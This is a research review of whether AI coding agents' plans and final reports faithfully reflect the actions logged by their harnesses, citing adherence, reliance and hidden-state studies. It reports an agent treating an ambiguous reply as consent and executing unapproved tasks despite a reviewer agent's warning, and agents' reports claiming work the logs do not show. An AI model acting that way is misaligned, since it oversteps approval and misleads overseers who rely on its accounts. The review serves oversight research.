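# Are agent-written plans faithful evidence of the process an agent actually followed?

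## What is an agent-written plan, and what could it be evidence of?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to read files, edit code and run commands. Many agents also write a plan, a text that sets out what the agent will do, and finish with a short account of what they did. Developers mostly use these texts to steer the work and keep up with it, but some also keep them. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stores plans in the user's home directory by default and has a button that moves a plan into the project for "future reference, team sharing, and documentation" (Cursor's *Plan Mode*). Once a plan is in the project, a colleague or an auditor may well read it as evidence of how the agent worked. How good that evidence is depends on who wrote the text and when, and on what the reader hopes to learn from it.

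### The loop and the three records it leaves

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a message with no tool call, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the same kind of loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, acting and verifying,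 and notes that these phases blend into each other because each result informs the next step.

A run of this loop leaves three records, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, set side by side for a large collection of real coding sessions. The plan is what the agent states it will do. The log is the sequence of tool calls that the agent made, with their results. The report is the agent's final message, its own account of what it did and what came of it. The model writes the plan and the report. The harness writes the log, as a by-product of carrying out each call, and the model does not compose it. (Vocabulary varies here. Bolin sometimes uses "agent" for the harness, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the harness a scaffold.)

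The three records are often stored in one file. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool call and result of a session to the same plain-text file, so the agent's claims appear alongside the harness's entries. They are still different kinds of evidence. A message in which the model wrote "all tests pass" shows only that the model wrote those words at that point in the run. To learn whether the tests passed, a reader has to check the output that the harness stored when it ran them.

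At least one vendor has told its users to skip that search. In its announcement of Antigravity, a platform for working with agents, Google (2025) used the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs" and explained that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Artifacts are things the agent produces for the user to inspect. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, they include an implementation plan and a task list before coding, and afterwards a walkthrough that explains what the agent did. Some artifacts are screenshots and browser recordings, which are closer to a log. But a user who relies on the plan and the walkthrough is checking the model's work against the model's own description of it.

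### The forms a plan takes

The most formal arrangement is a plan mode that waits for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's plan mode has the agent read files and run exploratory commands, then write a plan and ask the user how to proceed. The agent can't edit the source until the user approves, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions. Before approving, the user can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Cursor has a similar mode, and OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends Codex's plan mode for complex or ambiguous tasks. A plan from any of these modes may therefore be partly written by a person, and the finished text may not show which parts.

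Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the session leaves plan mode and enters the permission mode the user picked, which then determines what can run. In auto mode, for example, a second model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or use unfamiliar infrastructure. An agent could stay within those limits and still skip half the approved steps. An approved plan is therefore good evidence of what the user agreed to before editing began, but much weaker evidence of what the agent did afterward.

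Cursor's documentation advises users to revert the changes if the agent builds the wrong thing, make the plan more specific and run it again. This is sensible, but some of the revised plan's precision may then come from the failed first attempt. A later reader who finds only the revised plan will wrongly assume that those details were worked out before the agent built anything.

A second form is the task list, which the agent maintains through tool calls. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the model creates each item as pending, sets it to in progress when it starts the work, marks it completed when the work succeeds, and can delete items it no longer needs. The harness logs these tool calls in order, so a task list is easier to date than a standalone document. But the model sets the status itself, so a "completed" entry shows when the model declared the item complete and doesn't prove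 that the work succeeded.

Task lists are also becoming less common by default. Claude Code now supplies its task-list tools only to Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models unless the user opts in, because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Codex has an equivalent tool, `update_plan`. *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a code change of 31 August 2026 switched it off by default. Vaughan traces the change to teams that already tracked their work in an outside system such as Jira. The model did not always update both records, so Codex's plan panel and the team's board showed different progress for the same job. A team that uses the task list as its process record could lose that record through a routine upgrade.

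Agents also announce their next steps in ordinary prose, such as "I'll read the config, then update the handler, then run the tests". Some of this text is there to reassure the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends a short opening update on long tasks because users notice the wait before any text appears. Willison (2026), who quotes the recommended instruction on a blog, remarks that it makes a long task feel less like the model has crashed. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI instead advises developers to remove any prompting for upfront plans and status updates, because it can make the model stop before the work is complete. Whether a run contains a prose plan therefore depends partly on the model and its prompt, and a run without one may still have been orderly.

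Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to decide what counted as the plan in 5,851 sessions. They first picked out about 30,000 passages whose position and phrasing suggested that they were forward-looking, but only 27.4% contained an action that the agent said it would take. In 535 sessions the agent had produced both a task list and prose plans, and the two agreed poorly, averaging 0.275 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). They suggest that agents tend to write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after reading the code, in terms of the next few edits. Neither is obviously *the* plan, so anyone checking whether an agent followed its plan has to choose one or combine them, and the choice affects the answer.

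The most ambitious form is the "ExecPlan", which OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) introduced for long jobs. A developer adds a file of instructions, PLANS.md, to the project, and the agent then writes and maintains a design document according to those instructions. OpenAI credits a very similar file with keeping Codex at work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The document has to be so complete that an agent with no memory of earlier work could restart from it alone. Four sections are compulsory:

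- *Progress*, a checklist with timestamps that the agent must bring up to date at every stopping point.
- *Surprises & Discoveries*, for unexpected behaviour, with short pieces of evidence such as test output.
- *Decision Log*, which takes each decision with its rationale, date and author.
- *Outcomes & Retrospective*, which compares the result with the original purpose.

If the agent changes course, it must explain why in the Decision Log. Of all the forms, this one comes nearest to a process record, because an agent that obeys the instructions will write down its own departures from the plan. However, the model writes these entries itself, including the timestamps. The instructions also require the agent to carry every revision through all sections of the document, including the list of concrete steps, so after a change of course the steps in the finished file describe the new course. Someone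 who compares the finished file with a log of the agent's actions will therefore find a good match whatever the agent first intended. The original intention survives in earlier saved versions if the agent committed them to the project's history as it went, and otherwise only in the agent's notes about what it changed.

### Plans in public repositories

In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for agent plans that projects had kept. In May 2026 they screened 36,710 repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history), all of which an earlier filter had classed as serious software projects. They looked in the folders where plans from Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini tools would most likely be, and found 85 plan files in 10 repositories. One Salesforce repository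 held 66 of the 85, and one developer had contributed 64 of those 66.

The small number is weak evidence of how often agents write plans. Cursor introduced its plan mode only in October 2025 and saves plans outside the repository unless the user moves them. The search also missed deleted plans and those kept in general documentation folders or in the discussion attached to a code change. The 85 plans it found run from 14 to 901 lines. Of these, 54 have a section on implementation steps, 46 name the files and locations to change, and fewer than half (40) have a section on testing and validation.

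The history of these files limits their use as evidence. Developers record changes to a repository in batches called commits, and 78 of the 85 files appear in just one commit. Each of those 78 files has only one recorded version, so readers cannot tell from its history whether anybody altered the plan before committing it. If the code arrived in the same commit, they also cannot tell whether the plan or the code came first.

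It is also unclear who wrote the plans. For 27 of the files, a commit that changed the plan listed Claude or Cursor as a co-author, but that credit covers the whole commit, so the agent may have contributed the code while a person wrote the plan. Abubakar and colleagues state that repository data does not show whether an agent drafted a plan, whether a developer edited it, whether it played any part in the implementation, or whether someone committed it by accident. They describe most of the files as short-lived task records and leave open whether plan files improve the work.

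### Five things "faithful" can mean

Suppose someone asks an agent to correct the alarm delay in an infusion pump, a medical device that delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body. The agent writes a plan with five steps, and the harness logs five actions. The pump's makers keep a risk file, which lists the device's hazards and the measures against them. United States rules have also long required a design history file, the records of how a manufacturer designed a device, so a plan like this one could plausibly end up among regulated documents.

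| Order | Plan | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the alarm module | Read the alarm module |
| 2 | Write a test that fails | Edit the delay |
| 3 | Edit the delay | Read a test file |
| 4 | Run all tests | Write a new test |
| 5 | Update the risk file | Run that test |

The agent's report reads: "Reproduced the bug, fixed the delay, all tests pass, risk file updated."

The plan and the report agree almost perfectly. Each of the report's four claims matches something in the plan. This agreement is weak evidence that the agent did what it reported, because the same model wrote both texts and may have repeated the plan in the report. The log supports only one of the claims, that the agent edited the delay, and it cannot show that the new value is right.

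Whether the plan is faithful depends on what the reviewer means by "faithful". One meaning is adherence, the degree to which the agent carried out the planned steps in the planned order, which researchers have measured across thousands of sessions. The agent adhered poorly to the pump plan. It read the module and edited the delay, but it wrote the test only after the edit. The order matters because a test that fails before the fix and passes after it shows that the bug existed and that the fix removed it, and the agent never ran this test on the old code. It then ran one test instead of all of them, and the log shows no action on the risk file.

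Completeness, which is separate from adherence, is the degree to which a plan or report covers everything important that the agent did. Studies have also measured what reports leave out. The pump plan is nearly complete, since the only kind of action in the log that it doesn't mention is reading a test file, an omission that would matter to few reviewers. If the agent had carried out all five steps in order but had also lowered the alarm's volume while it had the module open, adherence would be perfect, but the plan would omit the change most likely to hurt a patient.

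Reliance is the degree to which the plan shaped the actions, so that a different plan would have led to different actions. A match between the plan and the log does not establish reliance. Nearly any agent with this task would read the alarm module and edit the delay, even without a plan, so agreement on those two steps is weak evidence. Writing a failing test first and updating the risk file would have been stronger evidence, because an agent could easily leave them out if no plan called for them, but this agent did neither as planned. An agent can also deviate from a plan because it is trying to follow it, for example when it reaches the test step, finds that the pump's simulator is missing and stops to ask for it.

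A reader may instead care whether the plan is contemporaneous, meaning that its author wrote it at the time of the work it describes. For a plan, that normally means before the first edit. If the pump agent had written its plan at the end, with the log in view, it could have listed the five logged actions in their actual order and scored full marks for adherence and completeness. The plan would then be an accurate summary, but useless as evidence that the agent had thought about the order of testing beforehand. The plan in the example is contemporaneous, but the agent then did something else.

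The last meaning concerns reasons. Suppose the pump plan had given the product requirements as the reason for shortening the delay to a particular value, when the model had taken the number from an old comment in the alarm module. The log would contain a read and an edit either way, so comparing it with the plan would not expose the difference. For the pump, that difference could be serious, because a comment can be years out of date. Such a mismatch is plausible, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point to earlier research in which models' stated reasoning diverged from the process that produced their answers.

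## Do agents carry out their plans?

The pump agent carried out only two of its five steps as planned. How typical that is depends partly on who wrote the plan. An agent can write its own plan after looking at the code, as the pump agent did, or be given one, usually as a list of steps in its prompt. The largest study of plan adherence used ready-made plans, so its results may not hold for plans that agents write themselves.

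Who writes a plan can affect how well an agent performs. *DCAS* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model running in Claude Code, fixed 42.8% of the bugs in a standard test set without a plan. Its own plan added 5.4 percentage points, and a plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 15. Those figures don't measure how closely the model followed the plan, because a model might fix more bugs with a plan that it only half follows. To measure adherence, researchers have to compare the plan with the log.

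### Agents with a ready-made plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) compared the plan with the agent's actions in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source harness. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real issues from GitHub projects, with tests that decide whether a fix works. SWE-agent's prompt contains a four-phase plan: navigate (find and read the relevant code), reproduce the bug with a new test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch by running new tests. The harness does not enforce any of these phases.

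Four models took part: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Each worked under eight settings:

- the standard plan;
- no plan;
- the plan without reproduction;
- the plan without validation;
- the plan with runs of the project's existing tests added near the start and at the end;
- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end;
- the plan with reproduction moved after the patch;
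- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps.

To score a run, a program labels each action in the log with a phase. Reading files counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running tests that the project already had falls outside the standard plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly.

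To calculate the scores, let P be the set of planned phases and R the set of phases that occur in the run.

- *Phase compliance* = |P ∩ R| ÷ |P|, the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- *Order compliance* = L ÷ |P|. To find L, take the position in the log where each planned phase first occurs, write these positions down in the plan's order, and count the longest selection of them that rises from left to right.
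- *Phase fidelity* = |P| ÷ |P ∪ R|, which falls below 1 when the run contains phases that the plan did not.
- *Overall compliance* = the cube root of the product of these three scores (their geometric mean).

In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts reproduction at action 1, navigation at action 5, patching at action 8 and validation at action 10. The plan's order is navigation, reproduction, patching, validation, which gives the positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. A longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which contains three of the four positions, so order compliance is 3/4. Only the first occurrence of each phase counts, so an agent can return to an earlier phase without penalty.

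The pump agent's log contains navigation, a patch and validation but no reproduction, so phase compliance is 3/4. The new test counts as validation because it came after the edit. The three phases that occurred were in the planned order, so order compliance is also 3/4. Nothing in the log falls outside the four phases, so phase fidelity is 1. Overall compliance is the cube root of 3/4 × 3/4 × 1, or about 0.83, which is high for a run in which the agent never reproduced the bug.

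That score is high largely because the four phases are so coarse. The same formulas give an overall compliance of only about 0.58 against the pump plan's own five steps. Even if the late test counts as the planned one, only three of the five steps occur (3/5), and only two of those come in the planned order (2/5). The agent also ran only one test where the plan called for running all the tests, which adds an unplanned step (5/6). Readers therefore need to know which list of steps an adherence score refers to.

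The four models differed in how closely they followed the standard plan. Devstral-small nearly always went through all four phases in order, though it also ran the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often omitted phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in the runs that fixed the bug. For the other two models, Liu and colleagues found no statistically clear relationship between following the plan and fixing the bug.

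When the researchers removed the plan, the agents kept much of their behaviour. Most Devstral-small runs still went from navigation to reproduction, patch and validation. GPT-5 mini also followed a version of this sequence, though it often skipped reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just read and patched code. All four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but large for DeepSeek-R1, which at first seems odd because DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least when it had one. Perhaps a plan can help keep a model on task even if the model doesn't carry out the steps.

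Agents could do worse with a plan missing one step than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it normally relies on that phase to catch and repair bad patches. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped even more, but its result is harder to interpret. In 349 of its runs under the plan without reproduction, the model wrote tool calls in a format the harness could not read, and many of these runs ended early. The drop looks more like a failure to use the harness correctly than a reasoned response to an incomplete plan.

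All four models fixed more bugs when the standard plan was repeated every five steps. Liu and colleagues had suspected that a plan loses influence as the prompt fills up with file contents and error messages. The result only partly supports that idea, because measured compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other three.

On SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average across models and settings. The comparison uses only 31 issues, because the models solved so few that the researchers kept only those at least one model had fixed under the standard plan. The DeepSeek models in particular alternated between reading and patching and often never reached validation. Agents may well follow plans least on the tasks where a reviewer would most want to rely on a plan, but 31 issues are too few to establish that.

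### Why a match may come from training

Liu and colleagues think the models learned the standard workflow in training. Many harnesses use nearly the same four phases, and successful runs on these same issues may have been in the training data. An agent that has learned this workflow will score well against the standard plan whether or not it uses the plan.

The setting that puts reproduction after the patch shows this. Devstral-small had followed the standard order almost perfectly, but under the new plan it mostly kept reproducing bugs before patching them. Its order compliance fell to about 0.75, the score the old order gets against the new plan. Its earlier score was high because the standard plan happened to match its habits.

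Different models also do different things with the same instructions. *Trajectory shapes*, by the software company nilenso, compared 730 SWE-agent runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 730 by GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro. The prompt asked both models to reproduce the error with a script, fix the code and rerun the script. Sonnet 4.5 made about three verification steps for every edit, and GPT-5 made about one for every three edits. Around 40% of GPT-5's runs contained no steps labeled as verification, but this probably overstates how often it skipped verification, because nilenso's program labels any rerun of a reproduction script as reproduction, even after the edit. About a fifth of GPT-5's steps also failed, often because the model, out of a habit from training, called an editing tool that exists in a different harness but not in SWE-agent.

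Even if an agent's actions closely match its plans across thousands of runs, we can't conclude that the agent relies on those plans. Testing this requires changing the plan and checking whether the actions change with it.

### Plans that agents write themselves

Self-written plans might be easier to follow, since the model can fit them to the task and to its own habits. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this with the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on tasks from four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified contains software issues. The model first wrote a plan. The harness then added it to the prompt and ran the usual loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time.

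The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the whole plan in its declared order. Each cell gives the lowest and highest percentages among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
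| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, excluding WebArena. Gemma-4-26B's result on SWE-bench Verified falls below that range, since the model kept the order in only 12.1% of runs. The table's WebArena row is somewhat uncertain because the paper's text reports a narrower range, 65.6–69.1%, and shorter plans. Some of the table's results for long plans also come from very few runs.

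Agents complete their plans least often in software, and they almost never complete long plans. This is partly because of how Oota and colleagues score a run. Their program discards any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step with an action in the log. Extra actions in between are allowed, but a run passes only if every step that the program can score has a match in the right order. If an agent carried out each step with a probability of 76%, independently of the others, it would complete a five-step plan only about 25% of the time and a ten-step plan about 6% of the time. An agent can therefore do most of what it planned and still have a low figure in the table.

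The rule may also count sensible behaviour as a break. One of the paper's household plans has alternative steps for finding a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. An agent that finds it in the fridge has no reason to search the countertop. Oota and colleagues accept that such plans are hard to compare with a single ordered list, and few of the plans took this form. More often, the model labelled its plan "sequential", meaning that the later steps were likely to change as the agent learned more. The program still compares the agent's actions with the original steps.

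People also find these judgements hard. Two annotators read 100 ALFWorld runs and decided whether each had kept its plan's structure. They agreed on 71, which gives a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.99, but they only had to identify single actions. Whether a whole run was faithful to a plan seems much less definite, so the exact percentages in the table deserve less weight than the decline from short plans to long ones.

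### Fixing the order in code

A harness, rather than the model, can control the order of the steps. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes why this may be necessary. In earlier work by Dhruv and colleagues, a program limited how many times two agents could pass work back and forth. Other loops had limits only in the prompt, and one ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30.

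Oota and colleagues built four versions of enforced execution. In the *predefined* version, the model writes the full list of steps and ordinary code hands them over one at a time, with no changes allowed. The *sequential* version lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result. In the *hierarchical* version, one model call splits the task into subgoals and others work on them. The *search* version writes up to four competing plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and has a language-model judge pick the best result. For the three versions with a single ordered plan, the code's records establish the order in which it handed out the steps.

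Enforcement often raised task success, but fidelity to a fixed list doesn't explain most of the largest gains. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model fixed:

| Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Predefined, enforced | Hierarchical, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 |

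The predefined version best isolates the effect of sticking to a plan. It helped the two weaker models a good deal, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the three, did no better with it than with no plan. The hierarchical version did best for every model, but it also breaks the work into smaller pieces and usually makes many more model calls, so its advantage has several possible causes.

The biggest improvement came on ALFWorld, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 48% with a plan in the prompt and 92% with search. Search gets several attempts at each task, so Oota and colleagues also gave the ordinary agent, which has no plan, three attempts and had the same judge choose among the results. That agent scored 53%, so extra attempts account for only a small part of the gain on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, however, three ordinary attempts did slightly better than search.

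Enforcing the order of steps also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them. On SWE-bench Verified, the predefined version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash planned an average of 4.8 steps per issue and completed 1.4 within the limit on actions. It completed the full plan for 1% of issues. The hierarchical version completed about 2 of 13.7 steps. These figures come from one set of runs, but the gap between planned and completed steps is very large, and the model still fixed well over a third of the issues under both versions. An auditor who knew that the harness had enforced the plan could still badly misjudge how much of it the agent had carried out.

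### Tests of newer models

Most of this evidence comes from weaker models than many developers now use. Liu and colleagues tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier, and Oota and colleagues used small or lightweight open-weight models. Tests of newer models used different tasks and scores, so the figures can't be combined into a trend.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) comes closest to how developers use plans at work. In the study, 16 developers each reviewed plans for two new features in an existing bookmarking app, once with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and once with the Waypoint planning tool, which the researchers built. The models were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then implemented all 32 approved plans unattended, and the researchers traced 51 commitments that the developers had introduced during review.

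The agents followed 42 of the 51 commitments. They followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint, but only 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. Waypoint turns requirements into a checklist and has the agent attach evidence as it completes each item, which may have reminded the agents of their commitments. However, the two groups of commitments differed in number and content, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

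Six of the seven commitments that agents missed in the ordinary plan modes concerned planned tests, a final verification or delivery in stages. One developer had asked for a closing check of the result against every requirement in the original request. The approved plan included this check, but the agent never performed it, and the session log mentions it only in the text of the plan. Whether the software worked was almost no guide to whether the agent had followed the plan. All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested behaviour, as did 16 that agents had built without a plan. One of the 32 passed even though the agent had stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

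*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, points to similar weaknesses. It gave agents 358 coding tasks with instructions about how to do the work, such as reproducing a bug before patching it or reporting which commands they had run. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of the individual instructions and met every scored instruction on 19.0% of tasks. Failures were concentrated in the order of work, tool use and reporting. Adding the instructions changed the task completion rate by less than one percentage point on average, so here too an agent could ignore the prescribed process with little effect on the result.

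More capable models don't reliably follow process instructions better. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) measured how often teams of agents completed a prescribed workflow. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 78.4% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.2%. The older Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 84.8%, although in an earlier round of tests under somewhat different conditions. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents worked on projects whose rules required contributors to verify their changes. With the same harness, GPT-5.5 complied in 92% of cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%. Without a reminder, agents opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 runs, so many of the failures to follow such rules may occur because agents never read them. Agents could also fail to read a plan stored in a project folder.

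An average adherence rate doesn't show whether an agent skips the same steps every time. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 6,541 commits by agents against the standing instructions in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions that they followed consistently and ones that they never followed. If plans work the same way, 70% adherence could mean that an agent carries out the same 70% of steps every time and always omits the rest, and an auditor would want to know which steps it omits.

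### When a departure is good judgement

Departing from a plan is not always a failure. Liu and colleagues found bugs that each model fixed without a plan but did not fix with one. Most of these differences were due to chance variation between runs, but 4 to 16 per model persisted in repeated trials. In the cases the researchers read, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, which it then spent the run trying to satisfy. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though the researchers note that it may also have remembered the patch from training. Skipping reproduction for easy bugs, as GPT-5 mini tends to do, could also be reasonable if the issue already gives the location of the fault. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a signal and not try to maximise it.

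Felder and colleagues draw on an older view of human planning, in which a plan can't settle every action in advance and is instead a resource that people interpret as they work. This seems right for software, where an agent often learns what the task involves only after starting it. An auditor therefore can't treat the number of deviations as a measure of misconduct. The cause of a change matters more, and so does whether the agent found another way to do what the abandoned step was meant to do.

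When what happened differs from the plan, the cause is often outside the agent. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work across seven projects, in which Claude Code, mostly running Claude Opus 5, worked through approved plans and task lists. The execution logs contain 154 entries for departures from the plan. The researchers didn't classify all of these, but they examined 11 checks that had flagged changes to files outside the completed tasks, and the agent wasn't to blame for most of them. A cloud-storage program had caused six. Three came from changes that the researchers had requested or authorised during the work, one from a verification command that rebuilt some files, and one from a check that an agent had run on its own initiative. The researchers designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code do the analysis, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

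Another case from the same projects is harder to defend. The agent in charge asked whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A second agent, assigned to review the list, warned that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the first agent edited the tasks and sent them out for execution without asking again. The researchers later ordered it to undo the replacement. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 763 reports (11.5%) of similar complaints from users elsewhere, in which an agent departed from the expected course, for instance from a plan it had agreed with the user. Complaints can't show how often agents depart from plans or how often users are glad that they did.

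A log can sometimes help show whether an agent departed from its plan for a good reason or through carelessness. If the pump agent had tried to write its failing test first, found that the simulator was missing and only then edited the delay, the log would include the failed attempt. In the actual log, the agent reads the alarm module and then changes it, with nothing in between that could have given it a reason to skip the test.

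## Does the plan drive the actions, or only come before them?

A plan can match the log because the agent followed it, or because the task led the agent to the same steps both when it wrote the plan and when it did the work. For example, the agents that Liu and colleagues ran without a plan still went through phases of the standard plan. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in the reasoning that models write before an answer. Information may pass from the prompt to the answer through the reasoning, or directly. If it passes directly, the reasoning can still correlate strongly with the answer without having helped produce it.

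### Changing the plan and running the task again

The test for reliance has five steps:

1. Fix everything except the plan: the task, the starting files, the model, the harness and its settings.
2. Run the task several times with the original plan. Models choose their output partly at random, so these runs will differ from each other, and that variation is the baseline.
3. Delete the plan and run the task several more times.
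4. Put in a plan that calls for something else, either by altering one step or by swapping the whole text, and run the task again.
5. Compare the actions. The plan had an effect if they differ more between plans than between repeat runs under the same plan.

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) ran a version of this test with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini. They chose 160 tasks in online retail, airline booking and everyday applications such as email and travel search. In each task, the agent could usefully look up either of two things first. Each task had two plans that differed only in which lookup came first. For a hotel search in Paris, for example, one plan put the hotels' ratings first and the other put their prices first. The researchers recorded which item the agent looked up first.

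If p(z) is the share of runs in which the agent looks up A first under plan z, the two effects are:

- *Swapping* = p(A-first plan) − p(B-first plan)
- *Deleting* = p(A-first plan) − p(no plan)

These are the results for Luna on the 96 retail tasks:

| | A-first plan | No plan | B-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up A first | 90.9% | 84.9% | 0.3% |
| Looked up B first | 1.0% | 2.6% | 94.0% |

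Swapping the plans changed the share of runs that began with A by 90.6 percentage points. Deleting the B-first plan lowered the share that began with B by 91.4 points, but deleting the A-first plan changed the share that began with A by only 6.0 points, little more than the disagreement between repeat runs (about 5% of the pairs with identical plans ended differently). Luna usually looks up A anyway, so deleting an A-first plan makes little difference. Someone who tried only that deletion would wrongly conclude that Luna had ignored the plan, a mistake Li and colleagues call the default trap.

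The default can depend on something as trivial as the order in which a customer's purchases or reservations are listed. When Li and colleagues reversed that order in a follow-up on 40 retail and airline tasks, the share of runs without a plan that began with A fell by between 63 and 98 points, depending on the model and the type of task. Swapping the plans still changed the choice by at least 96.7 points in either order. A deletion test can therefore give opposite results for the same agent and the same plan, so a swap is the better test of reliance. An auditor can still use deletion to check whether the agent needed the plan to act as it did. Luna mostly didn't need the A-first plan, although it relied on the plan in the sense that it would have followed a different one.

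These results are strong evidence that current models respond to a plan they are given, but weaker evidence about the plans that coding agents write for themselves. The plans came from separate model calls, not from the agent that carried them out. An agent's own plan will often match what it would do by default, and deleting the plan reveals least in those cases. The main measurement also stopped at the first lookup. On retail and airline tasks, a single sentence naming the priority had nearly the same effect as the full plan, so the agents may have been following one instruction rather than a plan with several steps. They also did not always follow the plan's priority. In the hotel search, Luna requested prices first in all five runs, including the two in which its plan put ratings first.

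### Whether the plan still matters later

Liu and colleagues suspected that a plan might determine the first action and then lose its influence on later ones. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this effect inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and researchers can measure how much a change to the prompt alters it.

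Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, worked through 80 tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld. Early in each task the researchers asked it for a step-by-step plan. They then made two versions of the history. One contained the request and the plan, which together they call the plan exchange. The other replayed exactly the same actions and observations without that exchange. Before every action they recorded the model's hidden state under both histories and calculated

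contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states. The contrast is 0 when the states point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Mehta and Datta call this method replay pairing.

The contrast was practically zero before the plan, when the histories were identical. It averaged 0.453 across 15 layers at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068.

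The experiment can't show that the model forgot its plan after one action. The plan stayed in the first history, so the model could still consult it. The second history contained the plan's effects, because it included the actions the model had chosen with the plan in view and the thoughts written before those actions, which sometimes repeated parts of the plan. The two hidden states could therefore converge even if the plan had shaped every action. For example, if a plan leads the pump agent to write a failing test, both histories contain that test from then on, and fixing the code is the natural next step in both.

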